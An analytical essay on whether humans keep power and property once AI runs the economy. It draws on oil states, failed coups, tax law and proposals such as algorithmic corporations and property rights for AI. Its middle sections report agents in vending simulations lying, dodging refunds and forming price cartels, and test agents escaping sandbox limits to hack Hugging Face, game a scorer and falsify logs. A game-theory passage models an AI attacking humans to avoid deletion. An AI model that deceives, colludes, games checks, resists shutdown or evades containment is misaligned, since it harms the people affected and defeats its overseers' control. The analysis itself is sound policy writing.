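Norway is the best-known example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It had been independent since 1905 and had let all adult men and women vote since 1913, decades before it found a large oil field in 1969. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and elected governments decide how much of it to spend. A rich democracy that automated its economy would start out much more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

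However, the Norwegian state has always depended on its people. They still pay most of the taxes that make up the other 70% of state revenue, do most of the work and can be drafted into the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not what would happen if the windfall supplied everything the state needed.

The Gulf monarchies depend on their citizens far less. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and gives most working citizens a government job. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, it gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for more than a year. Kuwait's elected parliament could question ministers, which is unusual in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. The government kept paying citizens' salaries. Kuwaitis have few ways to object if a future emir decides to pay them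 less, though someone who cares mainly about comfort might still call this a good arrangement.

Foreigners do most of the work in these countries, and they make up nearly 90% of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They can't vote, and the government can deport them. A small group of citizens lives comfortably on an economy run mostly by others, as humans would like to do with AI. But the arrangement works because the state sides with the citizens and has the weapons to back them. Foreign workers can't change the law, and they don't command the police.

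Rulers with oil money have also differed in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to only 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report these figures, attribute the difference to threats of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion, and spending on schools and clinics helped him end it.

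Drago and Laine don't expect this to help people under AI. A ruler who buys off a rebellion can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make rebellion hopeless. Their argument would also apply to Oman, where Qaboos might have spent the money on something else if he could have ended the revolt with machines.

Even the harshest oil states have needed people to pump the oil and guard the palace. Guards can overthrow a ruler, which is one reason rulers pay them well.

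### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home and, on August 19, declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, led the resistance from the republic's parliament. Tens of thousands of people surrounded the building to protect it. The Soviet government had thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks in Moscow but couldn't take the parliament.

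The plotters planned an assault for the night of August 20 and were relying on Alpha, an elite unit of the KGB, the Soviet secret police. Alpha's officers refused to attack, and several army commanders stalled or went over to Yeltsin. Three protesters died in a clash with armored vehicles nearby, but the assault never took place. The next day the defense minister pulled the troops out, and the coup collapsed.

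The soldiers could have taken the parliament, though many people would probably have died. Some of them sympathized with the crowd. Others remembered January, when Alpha stormed the television tower in Vilnius and fourteen people died. Gorbachev had denied giving the order, so they had good reason to expect that politicians would blame them again.

Soldiers don't always refuse, and when some do, rulers can often find others who will obey. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and other units opened fire on June 3 and 4. In October 1993, during a conflict with the Russian parliament, Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell the parliament building, which he had defended two years before. His generals obeyed after hesitating for hours.

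A ruler can also reduce the risk that soldiers will side with protesters by recruiting soldiers with no ties to the public. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy governs a mostly Shia population and has long hired Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries for its security forces. When protesters filled the capital in 2011, those forces stayed loyal, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces of their own. A ruler who could replace soldiers with machines wouldn't have to recruit abroad, since machines have no relatives among the protesters.

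Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a handful of people seize power because they would no longer need many others to cooperate. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey only him. Someone who helps build the systems could make them secretly loyal to himself, and this might go undetected until the army depended on them. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack weapons and outwit everyone else.

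Machines needn't be worse than human soldiers at refusing illegal orders. Developers could train them to refuse an illegal assault, and a machine with no career or family to worry about might refuse more reliably than General Xu's colleagues. But a government that controls its machines' training can test their obedience in simulations before it gives a real order, and retrain those that refuse. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 couldn't know in advance who would obey, and they couldn't change the officers' minds overnight. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent experts to look for hidden loyalties in military AI, and want control over it to be spread widely so that no single official can command all of it. These measures would restore some of the uncertainty that stopped the plotters.

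### Elections and taxes

Humans could also lose their influence legally, without a coup. AI-run firms could begin by spending money on politics. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that corporations may spend as much as they like on political advertising, provided they do so independently of the candidates. The ruling doesn't depend on who manages the corporation. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. People made that decision, but in an AI-run firm the AI managers could make it. The polluting factory might then spend its profits, some of which would belong to the residents who want chimney filters, on convincing voters elsewhere that the filters would ruin the economy.

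Giving votes to AI systems would do more lasting harm to human influence, and the history of the franchise suggests why a human government might agree to it. If elites share power with groups that could bring the country to a halt, AI systems that ran the power grid and the army would have a stronger claim to the vote than the British workers who gained it in 1867. A party that expected their support would also have a reason to propose giving them the vote. That party might be disappointed, as Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives were when they lost the election the year after the 1867 extension, but the AI systems would keep their votes whichever party they chose.

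Artificial persons already vote in a few places. In the City of London, the capital's financial district, firms appoint voters for local elections, with larger firms appointing more. In Newark, Delaware, a property manager legally voted 31 times in a 2018 referendum because he controlled 31 companies that owned land there. The city later changed its rules. Anyone can set up a company for a small fee, and copying an AI system could be even cheaper. If the law gave each copy a vote, whoever owned the most computers could choose the government.

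Taxes could push people out of their homes even if humans kept all the votes for a while, because a government that needs revenue will look for things that are easy to tax, such as houses, which can't be moved abroad. Suppose a woman lives on $40,000 a year from her shares and pays a 1% tax, or $4,000 a year, on a house worth $400,000. If AI-run firms bidding for the land raise the property's value by 10% a year and her income grows by 3%, the tax takes half her income after about 24 years and practically all of it after 35. She could then sell the house for more than $11 million, but she may not find anywhere cheaper to live if prices have risen everywhere.

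Native American landowners suffered a harsher version of this. When Congress divided tribal lands into individual plots, it generally exempted the plots from tax for a period. From 1906 the government could end the exemption early by giving the owner full title, and it sometimes did so without the owner's consent. Many owners had little cash income, and county governments sold their land for unpaid taxes.

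A government could tax AI instead. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for each dollar of tokens a user bought. They want the tax adopted before governments stop needing their citizens. It would apply only to final consumers, so businesses would pay no tax on the AI they buy to make other things. This makes sense while people do most of the consuming, which Irwin and colleagues assume. But if AI-run firms came to trade mainly with one another, most of the economy would escape the tax, and humans would pay it on their own shrinking share. Extending the tax to trade between firms would raise more money, but the government would then depend on AI for revenue as Kuwait depends on oil, and people would depend on the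 government's willingness to share.

Human voters could protect themselves while they still had a majority. Many American states let elderly homeowners postpone property taxes until they sell or die, and a legislature could offer this to everyone. In 1978 Californians voted to limit property tax to about 1% of a home's purchase price, with the taxable value rising by at most 2% a year until the next sale. Under that limit, the woman with the $400,000 house would owe about $8,000 a year after 35 years, instead of more than $110,000. But a simple majority of California's voters put the limit in the state constitution, and a later majority, with or without AI voters, could remove it.

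## AI agents and the law in 2025 and 2026

The officials, soldiers and landowners in the historical cases were all human. Since 2025, some direct evidence has also emerged about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies have put agents in charge of small shops and simulated businesses. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing them.

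### A shop that nearly traded onion futures

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

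Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools and more machines in New York and London. Claudius also got an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Weeks with losses became rare, though Anthropic suspects this happened despite Cash, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

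The agents came close to breaking the law at least twice. One employee proposed a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for \$10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

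Claudius and Cash seem to have been ignorant rather than defiant, since they backed down once somebody explained the problem. But they were also easy to fool, and shareholders would not want such a manager to count their votes. When the staff voted on a name for the AI boss, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for his preferred name. Claudius believed him and ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give Cash its job back.

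Humans also kept control of the money, because Claudius had to ask a person before buying anything. The sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, six models and a little over \$14,000 in total sales. Agents have since moved into ordinary retail, and Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor by one of them, Mona. None of these agents has yet controlled property worth a serious fight.

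### Fixing prices in a simulated year

Andon Labs can test newer models more cheaply in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year, haggling with suppliers and setting prices, and its score is the average of five runs. The agent starts each run with \$500, and each run is scored only on the final bank balance, according to TechFeed. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

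Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over \$8,000 in the solo test, against just under \$5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reports. According to Claude World, a fan site, the model got a 40% discount from one supplier by falsely claiming to buy from nobody else. The site also reports that the model's review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars, and that in the Arena it recruited all three of its rivals into a price cartel.

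Models have not become steadily more honest as they have improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also formed cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May 2026, only fixed prices, and did so less often than earlier models. But two weeks later, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

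Claude Opus 5, tested in July, is the clearest case of an agent breaking a law it had recognized. Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. The model recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It later proposed minimum prices and a division of products among the sellers. It paid customers a total of \$8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

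The agents cheated one another too. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the Arena round of July 24, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about \$7,400, Opus 5 with about \$7,000 and Kimi K3 with about \$3,200. Opus 5 did better when it ran alone, averaging \$11,182.

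According to the persistence answer, AI-run firms will keep their promises because each needs the others to do the same. These agents often broke theirs, but their truces were partly illegal cartels, which no court would have enforced, so the test is weak evidence of how they would treat an ordinary contract. The refunds are more worrying because a seller can cheat the simulated customers, like the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's model, without losing the business it depends on.

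The models might behave differently in a real shop than in a simulation, perhaps better, or worse if the profits were larger. An agent judged only on its bank balance has a strong incentive to fix prices if it can get away with it. The instructions for the Mythos Preview test even threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to hugobowne, in *Andon Labs*. The models may also have guessed that no real customer would go without a refund.

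Agents can also do well without crime. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, though he was praising his own product. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs attributes the lower earnings mainly to the model's trouble remembering things over a long run. The differences between models suggest that developers can influence how lawfully an agent behaves. They also mean that a shareholder whose firm upgrades its AI manager can't assume the new one will be as honest as the old one.

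### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

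OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how to fool the program that scored their answers, not to make money. They believed that the program would check how they had obtained those answers, but it didn't, and most of them already had an answer that it would have accepted without the break-in.

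METR concluded that the agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the results would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, though no human had given any.

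Some agents did refuse. One reasoned that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of the same model don't always respond alike, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that AI agents enforcing court orders would all act the same way. But the refusals made little difference because hundreds of other agents carried on, whereas the Moscow plotters of 1991 couldn't easily replace the Alpha unit.

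The known harm was limited. Hugging Face says the agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a news report in Vietnam's Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. The agents also took passwords and similar credentials, and entered an application that a customer was running on the cloud service of another company, Modal. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

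### How people stopped them

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Three days later, it announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Luck may also have helped, because a large share of the agents had stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not discover.

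Other agents then attacked OpenAI's internal systems. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests. It connected the tests to the Hugging Face attack the next day and admitted responsibility on July 21. It then locked away the research model and delayed other training.

OpenAI could do this without the agents' cooperation because it controlled the computers they ran on. But that control was weakening, and on the day of the alert, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed the message board activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI also wasn't using its software for monitoring agents'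 reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Under new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the agents unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be automatic. This makes sense, since agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour. But it would also replace people at another step between noticing a violation and stopping it, making everyone more dependent on the shutdown system working as people intend.

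Investigators already depend on AI to find out what agents have done. METR had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of their actions. METR saw only small trials of this technique, aimed at the scoring program rather than at humans, but it can't rule out having missed others. The residents of the factory town would face the same difficulty with an air-quality report that only an AI could check.

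An outside investigator with no legal power to demand records sees only what the company agrees to show. OpenAI also set the period that METR could investigate, though the two organizations agreed on the questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the independent review focused on July 7 to 13, which leaves out the spring's warning signs and the later attack on OpenAI.

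### Officials go after the company

On August 4, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face hack, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

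A private lawsuit that month asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the suit's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. In November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them suspend further AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control what they build.

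California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over alleged attacks by its AI agents during testing. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable," according to Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's claim that there were more than 80 such incidents in testing. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. The other alleged targets include foreign government systems that held medical information. The state is seeking money and a court order against the practices it considers illegal, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The allegations have not yet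 been tested in court.

Bonta blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and rejected the idea that this was a science-fiction story about rebellious machines. He said that California's laws against harming the public and deceiving consumers predate the technology.

He can take this approach because OpenAI has human managers who want to avoid losing in court, a lot of money to lose, and a base in San Francisco, where police and bailiffs are human. The lawsuits are evidence that ordinary law can be used against a company whose agents misbehave, but they don't show what a court could do about a firm with no humans in charge, in a state whose enforcers were machines. Even now, a court order to stop its agents from hacking would work only to the extent that OpenAI can control them.

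### Who answers for an AI-run firm today

At present, a person or company is legally responsible for whatever an AI agent does. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

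The same goes for software that sets prices. Schwartz (2026) describes a federal complaint against Amazon over an algorithm that allegedly raised prices, kept them high if competitors followed, and earned the company more than a billion dollars in extra profit. The Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon, not the algorithm, of unfair competition. The commission did not rely on the Sherman Act, whose ban on price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. If real vending companies let their agents email one another about minimum prices, as the agents in the Arena did, prosecutors would find it much easier to prove an agreement.

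An AI system can make nearly all of a company's decisions, but it can't formally sit on the board in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, because the state requires directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Some legal scholars think a person could get around such rules by forming a limited liability company, signing an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdrawing, so that the company has no human members. Whether courts would accept this is disputed. The law professor Lynn LoPucki expects criminals to be the main users of companies run by algorithms and wants to ban such companies.

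### The A-corp

Arbel and his coauthors would rather give AI-run companies their own legal form. They worry that legal authorities won't be able to tell which AI did what. In their example, someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and the others all say they did nothing wrong.

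To deal with such cases, the law first needs to connect each action to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They don't think this is enough. If a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law punishes the employee, because the company often could not have foreseen it. People who use AI agents will often be just as unable to foresee what their agents do. The law would then have to deter the agents themselves, which would require identifying groups of AI systems that last and have consistent goals. They call this thick identity.

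The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued like any other company, but AI systems would run it. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and they could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions taken with the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AI systems.

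Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from this arrangement by itself. Whatever an AI wants, it needs money and computing power to get it, so managers would share control only with AI systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and fail. Those that survived would act much like single agents, and the threat of damages would lead them to obey the law even if none of the AI systems inside cared about it. Few firms would adopt the new form voluntarily, they argue, so governments would have to require it, perhaps by making it a condition of access to American markets and computing power.

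The Hugging Face attack partly supports this idea but also shows where it might fail. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, so a penalty on the whole group might have been more effective than threats against individual agents. But the group formed within days and had no owner, and no bank account for a court to seize. The agents also used credentials that didn't belong to them, so an A-corp's certificate would have to be much harder to steal.

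A-corps would help the factory town with the first part of its lawsuit, because the residents would know whom to sue and the factory would have assets to lose. But a court can enforce a judgment against an A-corp only while the banks that hold its money and the data centers that run its AI systems obey that court.

Under the proposal, humans would own an A-corp's shares and might have to answer for harm they could have prevented, but Arbel and colleagues expect the company's goals generally to match those of its top AI managers. Even if the residents owned every share, they could still have trouble getting their filters if the managers wanted to expand the factory instead.

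## Two proposals: property rights for AI, and AI built to obey the law

Two proposals besides the A-corp would give AI systems a reason to obey the law. One would let them own property and make contracts, so that they benefit from obeying it. The other would train them to obey it whether or not they benefit.

### Why each side attacks first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it, and the company may copy, retrain or delete it at will. They imagine a system about as capable as a person, with goals that only partly match its owner's. If the match is 40%, the company has good reason to replace the system with one that matches 80%. The system can foresee this, and also that the police and perhaps the army would help the company. To be safe, it would have to disable both the chief executive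 and everyone who might come to his aid.

The model has two players, humans and AI. Each can either leave the other alone or attack. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, and for humans it can be as simple as deleting a file. The payoffs are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
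| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by a surprise attack and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't change its choice, because it already expects to be deleted.

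A legal right not to be deleted might help. Suppose humans could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it better, so that an obedient AI got 1,500 and the humans got 3,500. Both would prefer this, since the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and the humans only 3,000 by leaving it alone. So this works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could keep the peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because any improvement would leave the humans with less.

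### What small trades change

Humans and AI can't solve the problem with a contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue. A court can enforce smaller bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as both survive. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, to own what they earn and to sue anyone who damages them or their property.

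They leave out the fact that people and firms value money later less than money now, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. It can do more than that, because an endless series of discounted payments adds up to a finite sum. If trading with humans earns the AI $g$ a year and it discounts the future at a rate $r$, all its future trade is worth $g/r$. This exceeds 5,000 only if

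$$g > 5{,}000\,r.$$

At a discount rate of 5%, humans would have to be worth 250 a year to the AI, a twentieth of what it could seize, for trade to be as good for it as attacking. If they were worth only 200, the AI would do better to attack, no matter how long the trade would have lasted.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Let $V$ be the value of continued trade and $p$ the chance that the other side is about to attack. Trading is the better choice only if

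$$(1-p)V > 5{,}000 - 4{,}000\,p.$$

If trade is worth 10,000, the AI should keep trading unless it thinks humans are at least 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth 6,000, the threshold is 50%, and at 5,100 it is only 9%. So an AI that was slowly losing interest in human goods would become easy to frighten into attacking some time before it wanted to attack unprovoked. Salib and Goldstein recognize that mutual attack remains possible, but they think granting the rights would itself reassure AI systems by showing that humans understand what they stand to gain from trade.

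### When humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein's version of AI property rights depends on humans continuing to produce something AI systems want. They think people might do so even after AI becomes better at every job. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills \$1,000 an hour and could file her own return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant \$300 to do it, because she can bill \$500 in that time. An AI short of chips might similarly hire people to look after its servers, because human labor doesn't use up chips.

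But people do need energy, and an AI short of it would do better to maintain its own servers and take the power stations, leaving humans to "starve in the dark," as Salib and Goldstein put it. In an economy without human labor, humans could still sell their land and mines, but only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails when humans have nothing more to offer.

One part of their argument doesn't require human labor. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources. An AI certain to win would end up with 80%, so it would lose nothing by letting humans keep up to 20% in peace. But humans facing certain defeat would have little power to insist on the full 20%, and that share would shrink if machines guarded resources well enough that a war would destroy less.

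Assadi's version relies on AI systems' fear that their own property would be taken next and on their reluctance to disrupt the capital markets they use, so it doesn't depend on human labor. He told AXRP that he wouldn't give rights to models like Claude Opus 4.5. He has in mind later systems whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. These systems could refuse work, earn wages and own shares, bonds or land. Humans could own the same assets, but not the AI systems.

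Salib and Goldstein's model treats AI as a single player and can keep the peace between it and people as long as people are useful. Assadi's can protect people who are no longer useful, but only where there are many AI systems that depend on one another. Only Assadi's has much chance of working in an economy of competing AI-run firms with no human workers.

Some of the evidence that Salib and Goldstein cite for peace through trade fits his version better than theirs. In one experiment, researchers gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. They were investors in the other side's economy and didn't work in it. But a war would have lowered the value of their shares, whereas if AI investors seized the shares of idle humans, the firms would go on producing as before and the investors would own more of them.

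### The case for acting early

Patel argues for bringing AI into existing law partly because that law has already adapted so much. American legislators of the 1780s couldn't have imagined a company like Apple, yet the government they founded regulates it. He also thinks humans start in a strong position because they own nearly all the computers, factories and power contracts. An AI-run firm could try to build a separate economy in the desert, but rivals that leased human factories would grow faster. He compares humanity to Peru negotiating with China. Peru would look for a deal that rewarded China for keeping its word and penalized it for breaking it, rather than try to make every future Chinese leader love Peru.

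Apple is an imperfect precedent because its managers and staff are people the police can arrest. Humans' bargaining position also weakens as the firms grow, since the firms can buy or build the factories they used to lease. India's princes were also in a strong position when they made their agreement in 1947, but they had little leverage left by 1970. Patel's argument gives a good reason to reach an agreement early, but a weaker reason to expect AI systems to keep it once they no longer need anything from humans.

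He also warns against making the terms too harsh. If a democracy taxed or restricted AI heavily, growth might move to a country with almost no AI taxes or controls. The same competition between countries would weaken property rights for AI, since a country that let companies own their AI systems outright would attract the companies that build them.

### Who would build an AI that keeps its wages?

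Filan has wondered whether giving AIs property rights would in effect pause AI development. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a company that couldn't collect the model's earnings would have little reason to pay for it.

Assadi told AXRP that a company could build a system that freely handed over its wages if it knew how to shape the system's goals. He thinks Anthropic could easily train Claude to do this. If nobody knew how, companies would stop building such systems, and in that case he would want them to stop. He calls the proposal a "conditional pause." As a compromise, he suggested that the law could entitle the developer to part of what the system earned.

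That part would have to be fairly large. Suppose a system costs \$1 billion to train and earns \$3 billion, after running costs, before it becomes obsolete. A company that owned it outright would make a profit of \$2 billion. A company that received only a share of the earnings would need a third to break even. With a 10% share, which Filan thought might be enough, it would get back \$300 million and lose \$700 million.

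Assadi thinks wages would also give companies a better reason to build willing AI, because an unwilling AI that could keep its pay would earn the company nothing. He points to Virginia, where the state legislature debated whether slavery was too dangerous to keep after Nat Turner led a slave revolt in 1831. The legislature kept slavery. Assadi recalls that somebody compared slavery to tiger farming, which may be profitable for the farmer but endangers the neighbors. A company that forces an unwilling AI to work likewise keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk of a revolt.

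Once AI systems can save, they may come to own nearly everything. Assadi expects this to happen whatever the law says, unless nobody ever builds such systems, and sees no reason for a war over it. This addresses the fear that AI systems would rob humans, but not the dilution of humans' share of wealth. Salib and Goldstein, who worry more about what AI systems might do with their wealth, would deny the systems any right to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private. Courts could also refuse to enforce the contracts of a system that used its money to become more dangerous. These limits would slow the growth of AI wealth somewhat, but only while someone could still enforce them.

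They leave open whether AI systems should vote, noting that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without a vote. They argue that governments rarely tax such groups into ruin because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Humans who had lost their votes and produced nothing could not count on this protection.

### Did the Tasmanians lack a shared law?

A stake in secure property gives AI systems a reason to protect one another, but not necessarily humans. Assadi hopes that a long-shared property law would protect humans too. He bases this hope partly on the history of Tasmania, attributing the Aboriginal people's losses there to the lack of such a law as well as to the technological gap.

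The British settled Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. The governors granted the best hunting grounds to colonists as sheep pasture, and by the late 1820s the two sides were killing each other in large numbers. In 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law against Aboriginal people in the settled districts. By the mid-1830s about 200 survivors were living in exile on Flinders Island, where most of them died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend mainly from women who lived with sealers or colonists.

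Aboriginal Tasmanians shared a law with the colonists only on paper, as subjects of the same king. To explain this shared law, Arthur's officials handed out painted boards around 1830 that showed the British hanging an Aboriginal man for spearing a colonist and hanging a colonist for shooting an Aboriginal man. But the colony hanged four Aboriginal men for murder in 1825 and 1826 and never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. Aboriginal people generally couldn't testify in court, because judges wouldn't accept an oath from someone who wasn't a Christian.

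Assadi could fairly reply that he means a shared practice of owning and trading, which never developed in Tasmania. But the technological gap was also there from the start, so we can't tell from Tasmania whether the gap or the lack of a shared practice mattered. A better test is a group that had traded under the same law as its neighbors for generations and lost its property anyway.

Portuguese merchants of Jewish descent were in this position. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on how the Inquisition made its victims surrender all their assets and spent the money on finding more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The seizures frightened other traders, as Assadi's argument predicts. But the Inquisition kept the proceeds while others bore most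 of the losses, and it lasted from 1536 to 1821.

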